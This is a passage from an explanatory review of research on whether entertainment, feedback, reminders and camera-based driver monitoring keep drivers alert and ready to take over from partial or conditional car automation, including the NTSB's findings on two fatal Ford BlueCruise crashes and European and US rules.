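Jamson and colleagues at Leeds offered drivers films and games to explore whether a more entertaining drive might relieve underload. Other researchers had urged carmakers to counter underload by designing cars that keep drivers constantly informed, but the Leeds team objected that this would use up the attention that automation was supposed to free.

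### The argument for entertainment

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Watching a car drive itself is monotonous, so the driver becomes less alert.
2. An activity that the driver has chosen, and can pause at any time, restores alertness.
3. The driver still monitors the car, and gives the road more attention when traffic demands it.

A film can keep drivers awake without giving them any reason to look up, so the risk comes when they must turn their attention back to the road. Jamson and colleagues assumed that drivers would remain willing and able to monitor the car, and that the automation would keep safe margins without help. The second assumption fails in the situations that require a supervisor.

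A simple formula shows what entertainment has to achieve:

share of time ready = share of time alert × share of alert time spent watching the road

Suppose a driver with nothing else to do is alert 80% of the time and watches the road for 90% of that time. The driver is then ready to act 72% of the time. If a film raises alertness to 98% but cuts watching to 50%, readiness falls to 49%. If a conversation raises alertness to 95% and cuts watching only to 88%, readiness rises to 84%. These numbers are invented, but any activity that halves the share of alert time spent watching the road must at least double the time spent alert to be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out whether drivers expect to have to act, which mattered so much on the Swedish test track.

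### Drowsiness with and without something to do

There is good evidence that side activities keep people awake. For their 2015 paper *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues had 48 Stanford students spend 40 minutes on a dull simulated road. The car drove itself for three 8.5-minute periods. Each student spent one period watching an animated film, one reading a novel on a tablet and one supervising the car, in varying order. The researchers looked for two or more yawns, or a single eye closure of more than five seconds.

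| Activity | Drowsy in first period | Drowsy in second period | Drowsy in third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising the car | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Watching a film | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The paper's headline figures are that 27% of students were drowsy when supervising and 6% were drowsy with a film or book. These percentages seem to come from dividing the counts for the third period by all 48 students. If the order was fully balanced, only 16 students were supervising in that period, so the 13 who were drowsy would be 81% of them.

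The students who supervised last had already watched the film and read the novel, yet most of them showed signs of drowsiness within minutes. Any alertness they gained from the entertainment evidently wore off quickly. If a film keeps drivers alert only while it is playing, they cannot use it to prepare for a period of careful supervision.

Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 papers for the British Department for Transport in *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* and also concluded that some activities counter drowsiness. They describe an experiment by Weinbeer and others in which people relaxed in a self-driving car, then took dictation, did another activity or kept relaxing. Nobody in the two groups given an activity rated their own drowsiness above a high level.

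Drivers who are free to choose what they do can still fall asleep. Kinnear and colleagues also describe a study by Burnett and others in which 49 people made a simulated commute on five consecutive days and could do as they liked while the car drove. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday.

### Listening and talking

Activities that leave the eyes free avoid the most obvious risk, which is that drivers look away from the road. Jamson and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on a 2011 simulator study by Atchley and Chan, *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*. Drivers made a monotonous trip of about 25 minutes with no verbal task, a verbal task throughout, or one only near the end. Talking only near the end improved lane keeping and steering when vigilance was lowest, but talking for the whole trip did not.

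The effect also appeared on a longer drive in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, by Atchley, Chan and Gregersen. Students steered by hand for about 90 minutes on an almost straight road. During roughly the last ten minutes, some heard a word every four seconds and replied with the first word that came to mind. Lane wander in the table is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane.

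| Group of ten drivers | Lane wander in the last stretch |
|---|---|
| No task | 0.55 m |
| Word game on and off since the start | 0.49 m |
| Radio programme throughout | 0.46 m |
| Word game in the last stretch only | 0.38 m |

The drivers who started the word game late had wandered by 0.51 metres just before it began. Their brain recordings also changed in a way that suggests greater alertness. The radio helped less than the game, perhaps because listeners did not have to reply. This weakens the case for passive entertainment, which was most of what the Leeds drivers chose.

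This evidence does not transfer easily to supervised automation, in which the driver has to notice things instead of keeping the car in its lane. Talking may make noticing harder. Drivers who played the word game from the start later recalled 34% of the roadside billboards, compared with 64% for drivers with no task. Those who started late also recalled 64%, but they had passed nearly all the billboards before the game began, so their score is weak evidence of what they noticed while talking.

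*Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance* (Chan and Atchley, 2009) found the same pattern in a test of 30 students. Those who talked for the whole drive recalled 1.7 of five billboards, compared with 3.0 for those who did not talk. The researchers found no difference in how well drivers avoided a car that pulled out in front of them, but concluded that the benefits of talking did not outweigh the drawbacks. Poor billboard recall may not mean that drivers would miss hazards, though, since they may sensibly ignore billboards when they are busy.

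Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, came closer to testing supervision. They had 117 students watch a 45-minute video simulating the view from a Level 2 car. About 1,350 vehicles came the other way, and the students pressed a key whenever one crossed the centre line, which happened 68 times. One group also answered eight easy spoken questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another answered eight questions about the road, such as the current speed limit, and a control group answered none.

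The group with general questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, missing between one and two per person, while the other two groups detected 94.5%, missing nearly four per person. The road questions may have failed to help because students had to search the roadside for the answers, which took their eyes off the oncoming vehicles. Reactions slowed in every group over time, from an average of 1.03 seconds to 1.11, and the questions did not clearly prevent this.

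Mishler and Chen's results suggest that both boredom and mental exhaustion contribute to the decline in vigilance. Only one of the two sets of questions helped, whereas both should have helped if boredom were the only cause, and neither if exhaustion were. But answering eight questions in 45 minutes is very different from watching a film or talking on the phone. The students also had a hazard to find about every 40 seconds, far more often than on a real motorway.

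More demanding mental work can draw attention away from the road even when it leaves the eyes free. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, tested 33 people in a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars travelling about 0.3 seconds apart. Every 15 seconds a voice read out a letter, and the participants had to repeat the one from two letters earlier. They rated the mental demand at 71%. When asked to say aloud what they were thinking, they talked more about letters and less about other cars and overtaking than without the task.

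Thinking aloud records what occupies people, though, and they might still have noticed a hazard. The memory task was also harder than chatting or listening to music. Even so, participants felt less engaged after the drive than before it, with or without the task, so keeping their minds busy evidently did not make them feel involved.

### Reading, eating and using a phone

The clearest evidence against entertainment comes from an earlier experiment by the same group, *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* (2017). Twenty-two people each completed three 40-minute runs in a simulated platoon. In one run they had to detect red cars, in another they only had to monitor the road, and in the third they could do whatever they wanted.

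Heikoop and colleagues found that drivers supervising the automation detected 94.7% of red cars, with few false alarms, when that was their task. When they were free to do other things, they detected only about 40%, and many ate lunch or used their phones. They found the free run less distressing than the other two runs, so the activities relieved some of the distress of supervising.

The same people took part in both runs, so poor ability cannot explain the drop. They were able to watch the road for 40 minutes but chose not to when they could do as they pleased. The 40% figure may exaggerate the danger, since the red cars posed no threat and drivers who were free to do other things had little reason to look for them. But a real hazard can look just as ordinary until late. The high score in the detection run also suggests that underload could be relieved another way, by giving drivers a task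 that requires them to look at the road.

Reading does not always worsen a driver's response to an emergency, at least on a very short drive. In *Engaging with highly automated driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015) had 16 young drivers follow a car at 67 mph on a desktop simulator. For a minute, they drove by hand, watched the road while their car drove itself, or read aloud from a tablet while it did so. The car ahead then changed lane, revealing a stationary car 6.5 seconds away. In the automated drives, a beep signalled that the drivers were back in control.

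Drivers started to steer later and swerved harder after automation than when driving by hand, whether they had been reading or watching. The difference in swerving between readers and watchers was not statistically significant. Nobody hit the stationary car. Louw and colleagues concluded that being physically in control mattered most.

This experiment cannot show that reading is safe for a supervising driver. A beep signalled when readers should look up, and each person repeated the manoeuvre many times, so they knew what to expect. With only 16 drivers, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of reading. It could not reveal much benefit from reading either, because one minute is too short for drivers to become drowsy.

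### When the car gives a warning

Entertainment is easier to defend in conditional automation, because the car alerts the driver when it is time to take over. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, where every handover was announced, students in the third period took about 4.7 seconds to press the takeover button after reading or watching a film and 3.7 seconds after supervising, but avoided collisions about equally well in both cases. The car always completed the handover within five seconds, so the experiment could not show what happens when someone takes longer.

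In Zhang and others' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, cited by Kinnear and colleagues, holding a device strongly increased the time drivers needed to take over. Other visual tasks increased it moderately, while listening or mental work alone had no clear effect. Drivers may also take over before they understand the scene. In a study by Fleskes and Hurwitz, people who had been playing a game on a mounted touchscreen noticed a cyclist about 4.5 seconds later than people who had not.

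Researchers disagree about films. Kinnear and colleagues consider them riskier than browsing on a built-in screen, because a film holds the driver's gaze while browsing leaves room for glances at the road. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* classes films and reading as simple activities that delay drivers less than tasks requiring hands and spoken replies, though it acknowledges there is no consensus. The risk may depend on whether the driver has to put something down before taking over. Most experiments assign people a single activity. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied this with 32 people in a simulator and found that both the mix of activities and frequent switching between them affected takeovers.

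Preventing drowsiness may also help less when the car gives a warning. Kinnear and colleagues describe a study of 47 drivers by Feldhütter and others, in which tired drivers took over as quickly as alert ones, although they seemed more stressed and less confident. Other studies did find that tired drivers reacted more slowly. At Level 2, an alert may never come, which makes both drowsiness and looking away more dangerous, so watching a film is riskiest for the drivers who most need something to keep them awake.

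Even with a warning, people can become too absorbed. In the five-day commuting study, drivers gave about 70% of their visual attention to their devices and other activities on the first day and over 80% on the last, according to the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019). Some moved their seats back or swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses. As the week went on, more of them continued these activities after the car asked them to prepare to drive. The delay did no harm in the study because they had 60 seconds to take over, but it could become a habit.

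### Rules on what drivers may do

Rules for conditional automation are meant to make the return to driving more reliable. In June 2020, a United Nations body adopted a regulation for automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorways. According to Kinnear and colleagues, the car must switch off whatever is playing on its built-in displays when it signals the driver to take over. The driver then has at least ten seconds to respond, and if they don't, the car stops in its lane.

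Kinnear and colleagues favoured limiting drivers to activities on the built-in screen, because the car can switch that screen off but may have no control over a phone or a book. When they wrote, British law had not yet settled which activities to allow. They found no clear evidence for a list of safe activities, partly because researchers had tested many different systems and measured takeovers in different ways.

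The original regulation also limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in the same time. Kinnear and colleagues had warned that use at higher speeds carried significant risks, and that researchers would first need to find out which activities were safe at those speeds.

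## Do feedback and driver monitoring keep drivers supervising?

The Leeds team's reassuring conclusion about underload depends on cars giving good feedback about what the automation is doing and on drivers fully understanding that they have to supervise it. Cars and drivers on the road only partly meet these conditions, so manufacturers have added sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention.

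### Feedback about the automation's limits

The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was poor feedback, not automation itself. In one of his aviation examples, an engine slowly loses power and the autopilot silently corrects for it until it reaches its limits, when the pilots suddenly have to take over a plane in trouble. A human co-pilot making the same corrections would have mentioned how far they were having to turn the wheel. Norman wanted designers to give operators this kind of feedback continuously, even when everything seems normal.

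Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a version of this idea for ACC in a simulator study published in 2007. Their display combined time headway, time-to-collision and closing speed in one changing shape, so drivers could see how close ACC was to its braking limit. In traffic, drivers with the display were better at switching ACC off before it reached that limit. They also braked sooner and more consistently when a situation exceeded the limit, and had no collisions. Seppelt and Lee concluded that keeping drivers informed may work better than warning them at the last moment.

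A display of this kind depends on the car's sensors, so it would not show a stopped vehicle that they had failed to recognise. But designers know some limits in advance and could tell drivers about them. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such limit. Above 65 mph, ACC in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars at long range, and braking unnecessarily could endanger the traffic behind.

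The choice is defensible, but drivers have little chance of learning about it. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision avoidance system but doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. Experience can also mislead drivers, because the same car may brake smoothly behind a vehicle that it has followed to a stop.

### What drivers understand about their role

In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed videos of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. All had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance before. The researchers briefly explained Autopilot and reminded the drivers that they were responsible for the car at all times. A safety driver sat beside them.

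| Event | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Message to hold the steering wheel | 20 | 11 |
| Tone after the driver ignored the message | 7 | 5 |
| Driver mistook which mode the car was in | 5 | 4 |
| Activity unrelated to driving | 3 | 2 |
| Driver deliberately tested the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Instruction to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |

The most worrying result is the mode errors, in which drivers lost track of whether Autopilot was on. One driver, testing whether Autopilot would take an exit, kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, so for a moment nobody was steering. Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on and let go of the wheel without checking that it had worked.

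These errors support Norman's argument. The car displayed its mode only on the instrument panel, where a driver watching the road could miss it. For 15 seconds, one driver who seemed to be watching the surroundings missed the message to hold the wheel. The tone that followed confused the driver, who took hold only when the safety driver stepped in. Banks and colleagues call this a paradox, since Autopilot may free drivers to watch the road more but leave them less aware of what the car is doing.

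They also concluded that drivers were complacent and trusted the car too much, but the evidence for this is weaker. Drivers had their hands off the wheel for at least 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours. The true figure is probably higher, because this total covers only the 60 seconds before each message and the 15 seconds before each tone. But people can watch the road with their hands in their laps. In the experiment that produced the videos, researchers also prompted drivers to switch between manual and automated driving, which gave the drivers more chances to confuse the two.

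In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) survey cited by the NTSB, the share of Level 2 car owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Advertising may contribute to this. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial, which the NTSB criticised, in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

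### How cars check on the driver

The older monitoring method measures the turning force, or torque, that the driver applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor registers too little torque for a set time, the car displays a warning. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven manufacturers' systems from around 2017. Most relied on steering to assess whether drivers were engaged, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver.

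Steering torque is an indirect sign of attention, because a driver who is watching the road may hold the wheel too lightly to register and one who is reading a message may grip it firmly. The sensor can still reveal extreme cases. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

A camera comes closer to measuring attention. In the Mach-E it sits on top of the steering column, and software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. The software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the centre screen, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive. It can therefore detect a driver who is holding the wheel but looking down.

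The camera cannot detect what the driver is thinking or expecting. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track had their eyes on the road, so such a camera would probably have classed them as attentive. Ford did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment either. A separate Ford feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot work when the car is steering. Drivers can also evade monitoring, and IIHS tests how well Level 2 cars resist this.

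Warnings usually become more insistent if the driver does not respond. Cabrall and colleagues reconstructed Tesla's warning sequence from owners' videos. The border of the instrument display began to pulse two seconds after the first message, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, or about 940 metres at 70 mph, the car disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down. It switched on its hazard lights at 37 seconds. Volvo's system had a single warning, and Infiniti's apparently had none.

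The 2022 Ford system reacts much faster when drivers use it hands-free. It gives a first alert after they have looked away for five continuous seconds. If they are looking at the instrument panel, this alert is only visual, and a chime follows three seconds later. Otherwise the chime sounds immediately. The system then gives a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes the car to walking pace or a complete stop.

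### Do reminders restore supervision?

Drivers usually respond quickly to reminders. In the Warwickshire drives, 13 of the 20 messages to hold the wheel were not followed by a tone, so the drivers presumably put their hands back within 15 seconds.

But the effect may not last. When 14 people borrowed a Tesla for a month in the IIHS study described earlier, initial reminders became more frequent over the weeks. The NTSB cites research on a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, in which drivers got a reminder every 3.2 miles on average, or about every two and three-quarter minutes at 70 mph. Drivers seem to learn to clear the warning more than to keep hold of the wheel, though some of these reminders may have gone to people who were holding it too lightly.

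Reminders that keep drivers' eyes on the road may not make them ready to act. Drivers in the Swedish test-track study also received reminders, which could correct where they looked but not their belief that the car would avoid the obstacle.

Counting reminders or glances cannot show whether a driver would have intervened. A better trial would randomly assign drivers to cars with or without reminders, let them use the cars for several weeks, and then test how they respond to a hazard the automation misses.

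### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB investigated the two BlueCruise crashes mentioned earlier, which both involved Mach-Es in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash. The table summarises the agency's findings.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
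| Traffic | Sparse | No congestion |
| Speed | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Clear view of the stopped car | About 12 s | About 5 s, or less if another car blocked the view |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | 4 s on the centre screen, 1 s on the road | Towards the windscreen, but probably at a phone |
| Assessment by the monitoring system | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
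| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Alcohol in the Ford driver | No sign of intoxication | Estimated at 0.14–0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08) |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was using the centre screen to navigate to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. A 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the system never registered him as distracted in that time.

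The last alert came early enough for the driver to stop. He was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 270 metres from the stopped Honda, and needed about 130 metres to stop if he took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 0.7 g. He must have looked up at least briefly, because the warnings did not escalate. But a driver who looks up briefly may not notice that a distant car is stationary, especially at night on a quiet road where drivers don't expect one.

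NTSB cites laboratory research on how expectation affects what people notice in a brief look. People could usually spot a hazard in less than half a second when half of the road scenes contained one, but they missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of scenes did. The San Antonio driver had even less reason to expect a stopped car. An attentive person could have avoided the stopped Honda, since another driver had done so shortly before by changing lanes quickly.

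In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system misjudged what the driver was looking at. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what appears to be a phone. Investigators tested a similar car and found that its system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight.

Her speed also reduced the time she had to react. The bend in the road limited the view to about 160 metres. To stop in time at 71 mph, a driver braking at 0.7 g would have had to start within 2.7 seconds of the stopped car coming into view, compared with about 6.5 seconds at the 45 mph limit. A car just ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles, which may have shortened her view but was also a cue that something was wrong. The Ford's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away.

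The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the middle of the highway, where its heavily intoxicated driver may have stopped because of his condition. The agency attributed the Philadelphia crash to impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, together with distraction that also stemmed from overreliance. It listed the driver's speed and the fact that Ford's system permitted it as contributing factors.

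The NTSB asked Ford to improve its monitoring so that it detects repeated short looks away and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it. The NTSB also wanted tighter limits on speeding, and automatic emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It asked the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require effective driver monitoring and better crash data in all new Level 2 cars.

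Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. In a statement published by ArcaMax, the company pointed out that the investigation had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, and called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". This is misleading about the San Antonio crash, where the intoxicated driver was in the stopped car. In Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford says more accurately that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired. The board thought both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise, according to the trade publication CBT News.

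### What two crashes can and cannot show

The two crashes show that a monitoring system can classify a distracted driver as attentive with high confidence. They also confirm the danger on quiet roads. In both, the driver was paying attention to something else as the car approached, at high speed, a stationary vehicle that its automation would not brake for.

These crashes cannot show how often this happens. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. To judge that record, researchers would need a full count of crashes and the crash rate for similar people driving the same highways manually. The current count is probably incomplete, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia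 crash a month later, from the NTSB.

The crashes also cannot prove that automation caused the distraction. People look at navigation screens and use phones when they drive manually too, and a drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone might have crashed in any car. The San Antonio crash is the stronger evidence, because the driver showed no sign of intoxication, had owned the car since it was new and appeared to know what BlueCruise could do. If the NTSB is right that he relied on it too much, his knowledge of the system was not enough to keep him supervising.

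### Rules in Europe and the United States

European requirements for driver monitoring are stricter than American ones. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver is steering or supervising. In 2024 a United Nations body also adopted Regulation No. 171, which requires driver control assistance systems (its name for Level 2 features) to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to issue warnings.

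Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires eye tracking for its top ratings. The table compares its October 2025 criteria with the system in the two Fords.

| Feature | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
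| Detection of phone use | Not when the phone is in line with the road | Required, including near the top of the steering wheel |

The Euro NCAP criteria might not have produced another alert in San Antonio. The driver looked away for at least five seconds before the alert that came eight seconds before impact, and for four of the last five seconds. If he watched the road for two seconds after that alert, the count would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the crash. The recordings do not show whether he did. However, a three-second limit would have given him the earlier alert at least two seconds sooner.

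The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to help develop standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA has since done research but has set no standards. When the NTSB announced its findings in March 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise and said it would review the recommendations. In September, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, a driver assistance system made by comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

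### Other remedies

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on how to keep people engaged when they supervise automation in cars and other settings. They sorted its recommendations into six groups.

| Remedy | Share of studies recommending it |
|---|---|
| Support the driver's understanding and thinking | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the road and the task | About 70% or more |
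| Reduce how long or where people supervise | About 50% |
| Train, reward or select drivers | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels, for example by sharing control | Under about 20% |
| Avoid the supervisory role altogether | Under about 5% |

These percentages measure popularity, not effectiveness. Avoiding supervision probably scored low partly because the survey covered research on how to make supervision work, and people who do that research are unlikely to favour abolishing it.

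Sharing control is promising because it gives drivers something to do. Drivers stay more engaged when the car steers less precisely and lets them make small corrections without switching the system off, according to research that the NTSB cites. Feeling the imperfect steering also gives them the continuous feedback that Norman wanted. But shared control requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so manufacturers would have to give up the hands-free driving they advertise.

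Carmakers could also restrict the automation to situations it can handle. BlueCruise, for example, allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways. But its hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which emergency braking is dependable. The NTSB wants Level 2 systems to have maximum speeds that reflect what all their safety features can do. Such limits would help even drivers who have stopped paying attention, and so would automatic braking that reliably recognises a stopped car at highway speed. A recent US standard for emergency braking covers conditions like those in the two crashes.

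Manufacturers could avoid making drivers supervise in two ways. They could automate only speed and leave steering to the driver, which would keep people looking ahead but deny them much of the convenience. Or they could wait until the car can drive unsupervised and reliably alert the driver when to take over, as in conditional automation. This would solve the problem of unannounced failures, but drivers would still face the difficulty of taking over after doing something else, such as watching a film.

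In December 2026, Ford announced a second-generation BlueCruise that will drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver still supervises, according to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. If it handles more situations correctly, drivers will have fewer occasions to step in and more reason to believe they never need to, which is the irony Bainbridge described in 1983.
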